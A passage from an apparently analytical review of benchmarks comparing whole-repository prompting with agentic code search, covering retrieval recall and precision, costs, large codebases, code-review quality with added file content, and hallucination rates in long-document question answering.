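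The study also tested a form of partitioned reading, in which a system went through the whole text piece by piece and summarised whenever its window filled up. With GPT-5-nano writing the summaries and GPT-5 answering from them, the system got 58% of the questions right. Searching got 64%, but the scores suggest a set of only 50 questions, so the gap would be just three questions. With Qwen3-Coder both summarising and answering, piecewise reading got 50%, compared with 40% for OpenCode's search. Given how much Sam-Bodden's short summaries lost, summaries may work better for multiple-choice questions about a project than for writing or checking code.

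The second comparison, in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026), used a sensible method for texts too long for the prompt. It sampled 200 questions from the larger test that includes the repository questions. That test's texts average 188,000 tokens, and code is one of six categories. When a text exceeded 200,000 tokens, GPT-5 read it in overlapping windows and then combined its answers. GPT-5 scored 61.0% with this method. OpenAI's Codex agent, also running GPT-5 but with the text in a file, scored 61.5%, a difference of one question. Pre-selected retrieval, which put the ten closest passages into the prompt, scored only 50.5%. On two sets of much longer tasks, which required counting and combining details from the whole text, Codex led by 11 to 13 points, often by writing a program to go through every line.

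Search methods vary widely in quality. The third study, *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), compared two searching agents across four language models. The first looked up passages in a prebuilt index of embeddings and answered 65.2% of questions correctly. The second sent a subagent to explore the repository with text searches and report back. It answered 46.2% correctly, at more than twice the cost per correct answer. Of its failures, 41.8% occurred at the hand-off between the main agent and the subagent, usually with no sign of a problem in the final answer.

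The result shows that a poor hand-off can lower accuracy more than the choice between full context and search did for GPT-5 in the comparison by Cao and colleagues. It doesn't show that an index beats text search, because the two designs differ in both the search tool and the use of a subagent. *ContextBench* (2026) reports that agents repairing bugs also struggle to gather the right code, so a comparison with one badly designed agent is weak evidence about searching in general.

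### What each method costs

Jiang and colleagues put the average cost of a task at $2.60 for the long prompt, $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. They estimate that later questions about the same code would cost about $0.73 each, slightly less than CodeAct, if the company running the model stores the processed repository and reuses it. Reuse would save little on SWE-bench, because its tasks start from different versions of the code.

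Storage makes a bigger difference at current prices. At Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2, reading a repository of 900,000 tokens costs $7.20 the first time and $0.18 each time after that. Reading the whole repository is now cheap for a team that asks many questions about code that is not changing. It costs more for an agent that works with the repository in its context, because every step sends the whole context again, and twenty steps would add about $3.60.

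Edits also reduce the saving. Each token's stored result depends on all the tokens before it, so a change to one file makes the stored results for everything after it out of date. Putting the files that change most often at the end of the prompt limits this loss.

For small amounts of code, the long prompt may already be cheaper than an agent. GPT-5 Mini, working as a plain agent, averaged 21 turns and $0.12 to rebuild a file in the *RECUBE* benchmark. Hong, Ascoli and Choi do not report the cost of full context, but one prompt of 71,000 tokens could easily cost less than 21 turns that each resend a growing history. The map did not change the agent's cost on these small projects, and lowered it from $0.14 to $0.12 on larger ones.

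### Where the advantage changes hands

The larger projects come from an extension of the benchmark that merges file groups from the same repository. It has 138 of the same target files, with an average of 146,000 tokens of context and a maximum of 338,000. Combining the two sizes shows how reading compares with searching as the context window fills up. The table shows how many points each agent gained or lost relative to full context. Scores are the average share of tests passed, which gives credit for partly working files.

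| Model | Average code supplied | Share of the window | Plain agent | Guided agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 71,000 tokens | 18% | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 71,000 tokens | 28% | +0.4 | +4.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 146,000 tokens | 37% | −1.4 | +1.9 |
| Devstral Small | 71,000 tokens | 54% | +5.0 | +8.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 146,000 tokens | 57% | −2.9 | +4.2 |
| Devstral Small | 146,000 tokens | 111% | +20.0 | +23.1 |

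While the average input filled less than 60% of the window, plain searching never led or trailed by more than five points, with no steady trend. When the amount of code doubled, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-Coder both scored about one point higher on the same target files in the full-context version. But Devstral's full-context score fell from 29.9% to 13.7% when the code no longer fit in the window, and 39% of its prompts failed because they were too long. If those failures scored zero, the prompts that fit averaged about 22.5%, so these failures account for more than half of the drop.

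Full context is therefore a sound choice when the code fits with plenty of room to spare and the alternative is an agent without special tools, especially if the agent is a poor match for the model, as CodeAct seems to have been for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many projects are small enough. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 2% of repositories on GitHub exceed 100,000 lines, which would be 750,000 to a million tokens at the rates used earlier. But GitHub holds many small personal projects, and the systems whose failure would matter most are often much larger.

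Agents that search clearly do better than whole-repository prompts once the code no longer fits in the context window. They can also do better on code that does fit if they use a strong model and can test their repairs, as CodeAct did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some tasks depend on connections that an ordinary program can compute. On those tasks, an agent with access to the connections did better than either method in all six rows of the table, though by less than two points for GPT-5 Mini on the larger projects.

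All the models in the full-context comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Since then, million-token context windows have allowed larger codebases to fit in the prompt, and newer models lose less accuracy on long inputs. Both changes favour putting the whole repository in the prompt, but agents have also improved. A fair repeat with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would need to give the same model the same bugs and tools for running tests, and vary only whether the repository was already in the context.

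## What coding agents find and miss when they search

An agent can fail a task because it never opened the file it needed, or because it opened the file but wrote a bad repair. The resolve rate counts both failures the same way, so several recent benchmarks compare the code an agent read with the gold context, the code that experts marked as needed for the task.

### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the gold context that the agent read. Precision is the share of what it read that belongs to the gold context. Suppose experts mark 100 lines of the billing software as needed for the Auckland bug, and an agent reads 400 lines that include 80 of them. Its recall is 80/100, or 0.8, and its precision is 80/400, or 0.2. F1, the score that GraphWalks also uses, combines the two:

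F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This agent's F1 is 0.32. If the software has 100,000 lines, a model that reads all of them has a perfect recall of 1, a precision of 0.001 and an F1 of about 0.002. The model would score far below the agent, which missed a fifth of the needed code, even if the model then wrote a perfect repair. Because F1 penalises exhaustive reading by construction, a low F1 is not evidence that reading everything leads to worse work, and testing that requires measuring whether the task succeeded.

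### How much of the needed code agents find

*ContextBench*, from February 2026, has the most carefully made gold context. Its 1,136 tasks come from 66 repositories in eight programming languages. The researchers drew them from four existing benchmarks, favouring tasks that few agents had solved and tasks whose fixes changed code in many scattered places.

Annotators started from the human repair and traced the functions, classes and data that the changed lines depended on, which took about 40 minutes a task. The researchers then gave GPT-5 only that code and five attempts at the repair. If any attempt passed the project's tests, they accepted the code as sufficient, and a second annotator removed whatever looked redundant. If all five failed, two more annotators traced the code independently, and the three agreed on a final version. The gold context averages about 460 lines in four files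 per task.

A bug can have more than one valid repair, so the researchers repeated the tracing from alternative repairs for 82 tasks. The resulting sets of code overlapped by 95% on average. The gold context is still an imperfect standard for precision, because it leaves out code that a careful programmer would open only to rule it out. An agent therefore loses precision if it checks a second date function and correctly dismisses it.

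The researchers ran five agents, all using GPT-5, on 500 of the tasks. Each agent had to list the code it had used just before submitting a patch, and the researchers calculated recall and precision from that list.

| Agent | File recall | File precision | Line recall | Line precision | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 51.2% |
| OpenHands | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 49.0% |
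| SWE-agent | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 49.0% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 45.2% |

Mini-SWE-agent, which has only ordinary shell commands, had the highest file-level F1. The researchers conclude that the more elaborate agents may be over-engineered, but that conclusion depends on a score that penalises broad searches. Prometheus, which searches a graph of how the code connects, had the lowest file precision of the five agents but resolved the most tasks, 20 more than mini-SWE-agent. A lead that large would probably survive a rerun, though its lead of 11 over the next two agents is less secure. The three agents with file recall above 0.7 all resolved more tasks than the other two.

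This result favours broad reading, but only on a small scale. On average, Prometheus listed eight or nine files per task when about four were needed. The extra files evidently did little harm, which is consistent with Sam-Bodden's finding that whole files did no measurable harm. Neither result shows what a thousand extra files would do.

The comparison of four models, all using mini-SWE-agent, supports the same conclusion. Each line count below is the average number of reading steps multiplied by the average number of lines per step, so it counts code again each time a model reread it.

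| Model | Lines read per task | Line recall | Line precision | Line F1 | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 430 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 700 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 47.2% |
| Devstral 2 | 270 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 40.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 36.4% |

The four models have almost identical F1 scores but resolved between 36% and 53% of tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same F1 to two decimal places, but GPT-5 resolved 54 more tasks. The two models with high recall resolved more tasks than the two with high precision. This doesn't establish that recall caused the success, because there are only four models and a stronger model may be better at both finding and repairing code. Reading more code was not enough by itself, since GPT-5 read far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and resolved fewer tasks.

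### Code that agents open and then leave out

*ContextBench* also compared the code each agent opened with the code it listed at the end. GPT-5 left out 18% of the gold context it had opened, Claude Sonnet 4.5 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 about 43% each. If these shares refer to lines, Devstral 2 had opened roughly 70% of the gold context, about as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of its low recall would then come from leaving out code it had already opened rather than from poor searching.

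The researchers treat the omitted code as unused and attribute some failed repairs to the models not using it. But each list is the model's own account of what it relied on, and a model might use a definition without listing it, or list a file it hardly used. In these runs, Devstral 2 also sometimes wrote out an entire imagined debugging session in one reply, in one case with 107 commands, and submitted its work soon after the system rejected the reply. So the 43% is only weak evidence of forgetting, although the two models that omitted the most did resolve the fewest tasks.

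### When agents never reach a needed file

Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, built tasks from searches that don't start with a bug report, such as finding the tests that a change affects, the other files that a reviewer's comment concerns, or the source file behind a failing test. They logged three agents on 287 of these tasks. An agent running GPT-5.4-mini reached none of the needed files in 35% of the tasks, compared with 27% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and 29% for Codex with GPT-5.5. When the agents did reach a needed file, they usually did so by their second or third step.

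Some of these misses matter less, because in 106 of the tasks the needed files are tests, and an agent can write a correct repair without opening them. Qin and Xie did not have the agents write patches, so they make no claim about how many repairs would have failed because of the misses. But they cite SWE-Explore, a benchmark in which scores for exploring a repository correlated with success at the later repair.

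One experiment tested how much Codex with GPT-5.5 would benefit from better starting material by giving it different files at the start of 45 tasks. Codex could then use up to 16 tool calls to search and read further before submitting a final set of three files.

| Files supplied at the start | Tasks where it reached a needed file | F1 of its final set | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0.32 | 3.7 |
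| Random files, none of them needed | 73% | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| Results of a word-matching search | 80% | 0.40 | 6.2 |
| The needed files | 100% | 0.63 | 4.2 |

Supplying the gold context nearly doubled F1, but the agent only had to name files it had just received. It still fell well short of a perfect score, partly because the tasks need about 1.4 files on average, so a set of three usually includes at least one unneeded file.

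The result with random files is more informative because those files contained nothing useful, yet the agent went on to search more than twice as much and reached a needed file in ten more tasks. Twelve misses became hits and two hits became misses, a split that would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Many of the original misses therefore seem to have happened because the agent stopped searching too early. But F1 barely rose, so the agent often reached the right file and then failed to select it.

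Agents and search tools also miss different things. Qin and Xie compared Codex running GPT-5.4 with an embedding search that returned 20 files. In 17% of tasks only the search found a needed file, in 10% only the agent did, and in 10% neither did. No search method was best at everything. When the search started from a failing test, a map of the repository's structure did best, which fits the gains from *RECUBE*'s map of callers.

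Search tools were poor at detecting when a repository holds no answer. The benchmark includes 50 reported problems that maintainers traced to something outside the repository, such as a faulty external service. Qin and Xie let each tool return nothing when its best match scored below a threshold. For a word-matching tool, this lowered the share of correctly handled cases from 50% to 29%, because the tool also returned nothing for many searches that would have succeeded. A low match score is therefore poor evidence that the code contains nothing relevant.

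In the benchmark, the median file an agent needs has 515 lines, or about 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the relevant passage is typically 27 lines long. One needed file in ten has more than 2,000 lines, or at least 15,000 tokens. Most of the text in these files is irrelevant, but an agent has to know in advance where the relevant lines are to read only those.

### Answers about a repository

For questions about code, the comparison can include models that receive no code. *SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 720 questions about 15 Python projects, such as where the code sets a certain value or why a class delays a calculation. Answering a question takes code from three files on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each answer with an expert-checked reference answer and gave up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. The retrieval column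 below shows the better of two methods that put search results into the prompt.

| Model | No code | Retrieval | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.8 | 64.9 | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 54.6 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.5 | 62.4 | 67.7 | 66.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.4 | 66.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 |

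Models that saw no code still earned more than half the marks, largely for clear and relevant writing, but they scored only 7 to 10 out of 20 for correctness. A fluent guess can therefore get a respectable total score, and a supervisor who judges answers by how well they read would have trouble recognizing it as a guess.

Searching agents clearly beat retrieval with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, and modestly beat it with GPT-5.1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the OpenHands agent and retrieval tied. The smallest model did much worse with SWE-agent than with retrieval. The agents' most consistent advantage was completeness. Gemini's answers were more complete with OpenHands than with retrieval (9.6 against 8.8) but less correct (10.8 against 11.5). None of the methods put a whole repository in the prompt, so the results only compare ways of searching.

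In August 2026, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues used the same 720 questions to compare an embedding index with a subagent that searched and reported back. The index won easily, whereas single agents usually matched or beat retrieval in *SWE-QA*. Those agents did their own searching and kept what they read, which strengthens the suspicion that the hand-off to a subagent did more damage than the searching itself.

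Their study also sorted every failed answer by cause. The agent with the index failed 631 times. In 54% of those failures, it never found the right code, after an average of 12.6 tool calls. In another 18%, it answered after reading little or nothing, and in 17%, it read the right file but misreported it. The agent with a subagent failed 990 times. It didn't find the code in 24% of those failures, and far more came from the broken hand-offs.

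In 178 of the failed answers, about 3% of all answers, the agent said that the code in the question did not exist. These errors are a particular problem for anyone who relies on a search to confirm that something is absent.

Most of these benchmarks use popular open-source projects, so they probably overstate the agents' ability. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changed how the SWE-bench Verified repositories looked without changing what their code did. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model. Agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra ones went to exploring the repository and locating the fault. On *SWE-QA*, disguising the code lowered scores by 0.8 to 4.6 points, and agents took 18% to 43% more actions. Agents seem to navigate well-known projects partly by remembering where things are, which they cannot do in private code.

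### Very large codebases

Searching should matter most when the code is too large to fit in a context window, but good evidence on such codebases is scarce. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Salesforce, describes its 8,000 tasks as spanning 10,000 to a million tokens. The projects are smaller than this implies. Half have fewer than 5,800 lines, or about 50,000 tokens, and the largest has 41,000 lines, or 300,000 to 400,000 tokens. They are also artificial, generated by an automated pipeline for an earlier benchmark, *LoCoBench* (2025).

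The main finding is that agents which explored more thoroughly scored higher on comprehension but lower on efficiency, with a correlation of −0.42 between the two scores. Some of this trade-off is probably built in, because extra reading takes extra steps. Salesforce's *Beyond 100K Tokens* summarises the results by claiming that strategic exploration "beats exhaustive reading", but it reports comparable understanding and 5% to 6% better efficiency, so the advantage is in efficiency. The benchmark's evidence on understanding leans towards the thorough agents.

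Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, has several million lines of code. In April 2026, an engineer writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, took nine bugs that contributors were fixing at the time and gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the problem descriptions. One version of the agent had only results from a search index, one had only a local copy of the code and text search, and one had both. Each had five minutes per bug. The engineer compared the agent's patches with the contributors' patches.

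The agents often found the right code but then repaired too little, although he had expected success to depend on finding it. In one bug, two separate pieces of code sorted containers in the wrong order, and the version with only the index corrected just one of them. In another, both versions with a local copy noticed that someone had already made part of the repair, and stopped there. When the problem description named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, all three versions did well and the search method hardly mattered.

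Nine bugs are too few to rank the search methods. The five-minute limit may have cut some searches short, but most runs ended well before then, so the agents usually stopped on their own.

Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* draws on many more runs (1,281) from a benchmark called CodeScaleBench. Sourcegraph sells code search and built the benchmark, so its results need some caution. Sourcegraph compared agents that had ordinary text search and file reading with agents that also had its index, which can list every place that uses a given function. On a scale from zero to one, the index raised the average score by 0.259 in codebases of 400,000 to 2 million lines but lowered it by 0.080 in smaller ones. Sourcegraph has no reason to invent the drop, which suggests that plain text search is enough for most projects.

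The failures Sourcegraph describes in large codebases resemble those in Kubernetes. One task required changes to seven files in a finance library. The agent with text search changed two of them and scored 0.32. With the index, it found all seven and scored 0.80. Another agent, asked how Kubernetes allocates a resource, followed references from file to file for 6,000 seconds and produced no answer. With the index, it answered in 89 seconds and scored 0.90.

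A vendor chose these examples, but independent researchers have also seen agents keep exploring without stopping. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a limit of 120 commands and found that they tended to use them all exploring and submit nothing. To prevent this, the researchers added a running count of the commands used.

In a later comparison, Sourcegraph reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the index scored 0.698 on nine tasks, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 0.568 with the whole repository on disk and no index. Fable 5 still had to search those files, so the result doesn't show how well it would do after reading all of them. Sourcegraph also chose tasks that depend heavily on finding code. Giving Fable 5 the index too would have separated the effect of the index from the difference between the models.

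### Which failures more reading could cure

Some agents fail because the needed file never enters the context. *ContextBench* describes a bug in Django, a popular web framework, for which Agentless searched the folders that matched words in the bug report and never opened the file that produced the error. A text search for the error code in the report might have led it straight to the file. More reading could prevent this kind of failure, and loading the whole repository certainly would if the code fitted. More of the same searching may not help, since the agents in the study by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues had already made a dozen calls on average when they failed to find the code.

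When an agent opens the right file but reads too little of it, reading the rest is a remedy that takes fewer tokens. While repairing a bug in the Python library requests, Prometheus read two methods of a class but not the one that creates new objects. It then passed that method a kind of data it could not accept, and 26 tests failed. Reading the whole class would have shown it what the method accepts, for very few tokens. This is the best single example in favour of reading a file in full before changing code that depends on it.

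Reading more code is less certain to help when an agent fixes a fault in one place and overlooks similar faults elsewhere. In another Django bug, the software ignored the time zone set for a database. OpenHands corrected the code for MySQL databases but left the same fault in the code for SQLite and Oracle, although it had listed the folders for both and reproduced the bug in SQLite. With the whole codebase in context, it might have noticed the similar code, or it might have stopped at the first plausible fix, as the agents did in Kubernetes. Requiring the agent to list and check every similar place would address the mistake more directly, and would take a few searches in most repositories.

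When an agent finds code and then loses track of it, reading more could make the problem worse. Reopening the relevant file just before the edit is a better remedy, as it is after compaction.

Models still make reasoning errors when all the code they need is in context. In the study by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, the agents that misread the right file had opened about four times as many files as those that never found it. In one of the Kubernetes bugs, the correct repair passed an error to the calling function, which could then decide whether to ignore it. All three versions of the agent instead suppressed the error where it arose. Testing how the calling function behaves, or having the change reviewed by someone who knows why that function needs the error, is more likely to catch this mistake than adding more files to the prompt.

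## When added file content made reviews and answers less faithful

In a code review, a single accuracy score can hide what went wrong. Suppose a programmer repairs the Auckland fault by editing a function called invoice_date in core/clock.py, so that it takes the date from the local time instead of from Greenwich time. Further down the same file, due_date has the same fault, which she doesn't notice. She asks a model to review her change, and it could make any of these mistakes:

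- It approves the change without mentioning due_date, so it has missed a real problem.
- It warns that invoice_date will crash for an office with no time zone, although another file gives every office one. It has invented a problem.
- It states that invoice_date still converts to Greenwich time before taking the date. It has misdescribed code that it was given.

Reading more could prevent the missed problem if due_date was outside the text the model received. It could also prevent the invented problem, because the other file shows that the problem doesn't exist. It cannot prevent the misdescription, because the misdescribed line is already in the context. Added text could therefore reduce one kind of error and increase another.

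The usual scores blur these differences. Recall counts only missed problems. Precision counts inventions and misdescriptions together, and also penalises correct comments that no human reviewer made. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes a checker aimed at misdescription. In one example, a review comment said the code called .length() directly on a request header. The checker compared this claim with the changed lines and found it false.

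### Lower scores with file content in the prompt

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) is the most direct test of added context in code review. Kumar, an independent researcher, collected 350 pull requests from 65 open-source projects, along with their human reviewers' comments. Eight models reviewed a sample of 100 pull requests. In the first setting, they received a short summary and the diff, which lists the lines a change adds and removes. The second setting added code from the changed files, and the third added the outlines of tests.

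GPT-5.2 then labelled each comment as confirmed by a human comment, plausible, or fabricated. The overall score is based mainly on recall and precision, minus penalties for fabricated and repeated comments.

| Model | Diff and summary | With file content | With test outlines too | Fabricated comments, average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 22.7% |
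| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 31.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 19.3% |
| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 41.7% |

All eight models scored lower with the most context than with the least. Kumar describes a steady decline, but both Mistral models recovered slightly when the test outlines were added. Nearly all of the drop came at the step that added file content, where the average score fell from 0.147 to 0.110.

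Adding file content lowered both models' scores on pull requests with issues that depend on the unchanged code around a change, where it should have helped most. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.20 to 0.10. On issues visible in the changed lines, neither model's score moved by more than 0.02.

The reviews clearly got worse by Kumar's measure, but his results don't show whether the models found fewer issues, fabricated more, or both. He calls the drop a collapse in detection, but 0.22 and 0.10 are overall scores, which either kind of error could lower that far. He gives detection rates only for the simplest setting, where the models found 21% to 31% of the issues that humans had raised, and his fabrication rates are averages over all three settings. He mentions increased hallucination in the fullest setting but gives no figure for it.

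### Why 200 extra tokens could matter

Prompt length is unlikely to be the cause. The prompts averaged about 2,000 tokens in the first setting, 2,200 in the second and 2,500 in the third. Under softmax, a relevant token whose attention score is 10 higher than every other token's would receive a weight of 0.92 at 2,000 tokens and 0.90 at 2,500.

Kumar also rejects length as the sole explanation. He concludes that models cannot reliably tell changed lines from unchanged ones when both appear in one stream of text. He believes he has ruled out poorly chosen content as the cause, because a program selected the functions around each change. But his description of how he built the prompts suggests two simpler explanations.

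One possible explanation is that the file content pushed out part of the diff. The added file content was 400 to 800 tokens long, but the whole prompt grew by only 200. If both figures are right, 200 to 600 tokens of other text must have been cut. Kumar does not report how much of the diff remained in each setting, so this explanation is an inference.

Even in the simplest setting, the prompt often left out part of the change, so the models could not have found issues in that part. The prompt included changes to at most four files, while the average pull request in the collection changes nine. That average request adds 218 lines and removes 63, which takes 2,100 to 2,800 tokens, but the prompt had room for only 800 to 1,200 tokens of diff.

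The other explanation is that the added code was out of date, because Kumar took the file content from the version before the change. In the billing example, the diff would contain the new invoice_date, and the file content would contain the old one, which still converts to Greenwich time. A model that mixed them up would report a fault that the programmer had just fixed. The old version is an especially confusing distractor because it has the same name as the new one and nearly the same text.

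The prompt also asked for four to six issues per pull request, which encourages a model to report issues even when it has little context. The judge was itself a model. When the scoring rules were applied independently to 30 comments, 25 of the results matched the judge's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a second judge, agreed with the first on 100 of 127 and ranked the three settings in the same order. These checks give reasonable support for the direction of the result, but both are small.

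The paper also gives two incompatible breakdowns of its pull requests. In one, 34% have issues visible in the changed lines, 40% have issues that can be found only with the surrounding code, and 26% have issues that require other files. In the other, the shares are 66%, 21% and 12%. The test sample was split 40%, 40% and 20%. If the second breakdown is correct, the sample contained about twice the usual share of the requests on which file content hurt reviews most, so the loss on a typical set would be smaller.

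*SWE-PRBench* therefore provides good evidence that a badly assembled 2,200-token prompt can be worse than a simpler one, but little evidence about reading whole files, because none of the prompts had room for them.

### Retrieved code and searching agents in *AACR-Bench*

In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of known issues. They began with 391 comments from human reviews of 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Six models then proposed more, and 80 engineers checked them, which brought the total to 1,505. A reviewer could spot half of these issues from the diff alone, but a third require the rest of the file and 15% require other parts of the repository.

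Five models reviewed the changes under four conditions. In the simplest, they received one block of changed lines at a time, with the pull request's title and description. In two others, they also received the three most similar pieces of code from the repository, selected by BM25 in one condition and by embeddings in the other. In the fourth, the model worked inside Claude Code and gathered its own context.

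The paper's most striking result, a 31% drop in Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 with BM25, appears to come from a labelling error. The paper also reports recall for each of the three groups of issues. Averaging Claude's BM25 figures, weighted by group size, gives a recall of 43.59%, but the main results list 35.75% for Claude and 43.59% for GPT-5.2. The other BM25 rows are misplaced in the same way. The table below matches each row to the correct model and gives recall, then precision, in percent.

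| Model | Diff only | With BM25 | With embeddings | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 / 8.7 | 43.6 / 8.8 | 42.9 / 8.0 | 10.1 / 39.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.1 / 7.0 | 45.9 / 6.7 | 47.2 / 6.7 | 3.0 / 9.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.5 / 5.6 | 35.8 / 5.8 | 36.4 / 5.1 | 4.8 / 11.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.6 / 11.3 | 27.4 / 10.9 | 27.0 / 11.0 | 4.7 / 11.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 27.4 / 9.4 | 26.3 / 10.2 | 24.3 / 10.2 | 4.4 / 15.3 |

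With the rows corrected, the retrieved code had little effect on F1. BM25 changed no model's score by more than 0.7 points, and embeddings changed none by more than one. The retrieved code did not help even with issues that depend on other files, where BM25 left Claude's recall at 38.6% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 42.9% to 40.3%.

One of the paper's examples suggests why. A pull request added a badly named entry to a file of Russian translations, and BM25 retrieved a function that handles the arrow keys and two lines that import other code, none of which was relevant to the entry's name. Claude spotted the mistake anyway, because it was visible in the diff. Code that resembles a change is often not the code that determines whether the change is right, as with the missing "fix ingredients" in bug repair.

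With the diff alone, Claude wrote about 7,400 comments and matched 645 of the known issues. As an agent, it wrote about 380 comments and matched 152 issues. A supervisor relying on the agent would have far fewer false alarms to read but would miss 90% of the known issues.

Much of the agent's low recall resulted from its instructions, and gathering context may have had little to do with it. The agent was told to ignore style preferences, subjective suggestions and any issue it was not certain about, and to have a subagent confirm each finding. The single-shot instructions included a request for comments on readability and maintainability, which make up 42% of the known issues.

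Zhang and colleagues also report that agents did relatively better on issues requiring the whole repository. Their figures are unreliable because Claude's recall averages 13.9% across the three groups but is 10.1% overall.

Precision in this benchmark is also a poor measure of how often a model invents problems, because a correct comment counts as wrong if it is not among the 1,505. The paper's example of an invented problem appears to be a real problem. The code under review used Python's find function as a yes-or-no test of whether a type name contains "cha". Claude commented that find returns −1 when the text is absent, and that Python treats −1 as true. Both statements are correct, and the test does go wrong as Claude described.

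### Reviews that improved with chosen code

A standard diff shows only three unchanged lines on either side of a change, which *LAURA* (2025) describes as often too little for a reviewer. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving a model more context. DeepSeek-V3 reviewed 1,438 small changes to Go programs. A second model then edited the code according to each comment, and a review counted as successful if any of those edits exactly matched the programmer's final revision.

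| Code added to the change | Average lines added | Comments per review | Successful reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1 | 21.8% |
| Random pieces of files in the same change | 149 | 3.9 | 23.0% |
| Enclosing function and similar code from those files | 149 | 4.1 | 25.6% |
| The same, plus definitions and uses of the names involved | 216 | 4.3 | 24.9% |

Reviews based on human comments succeeded 36.1% of the time by the same measure, so an increase from 21.8% to 25.6% closes about a quarter of the gap. Part of the increase may come from the extra comments, since each is another chance to match. But relevance also mattered, because the success rate was 2.6 points higher with the chosen code than with the same amount of random code, and the number of comments was almost the same.

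The drop in the last row does not establish that the extra definitions did harm, because it is only ten reviews and the fullest version scored highest with simpler instructions. Sun and colleagues do describe a case that fits distraction. A branch of code that handled encrypted TLS traffic passed the value "http" where it should have passed "tls". The model flagged the error when it was given similar code from elsewhere to compare, but missed it when it was also given the definitions and uses.

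Differences in the prompts may explain why these results point in the opposite direction from Kumar's. Sun and colleagues included each small change in full and added other code. They took that code from the version after the change and marked any edited lines in it, so the model never had an unlabelled old copy to confuse with the new one. This explanation is only plausible, because the studies also differ in language, models and scoring. Sun and colleagues also did not count invented comments, so although the reviews identified more of what humans had wanted changed, they may also have contained more false statements.

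### Invented answers as documents grow

Invention is easier to measure when the researcher knows that no answer exists. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated business-style documents from a database of made-up facts. The study then asked 35 open-weight models about people and things absent from the documents, or about details that a document left out, so any specific answer was invented. The table gives each model's lowest rate of invented answers across the randomness settings tested.

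| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | – |

Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 invented more answers at the longer length and the other seven invented fewer. The median change was an increase of about four points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens invented answers to more than 10% of these questions. Models differed from one another by much more than the usual effect of length, although GLM 4.6 went from one of the more reliable models to the worst.

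Llama 3.1 8B invented fewer answers at 128,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 54% to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B was good at finding facts, answering 90% of the questions about single documents correctly at 32,000 tokens, but it still invented answers to about half of the unanswerable questions.

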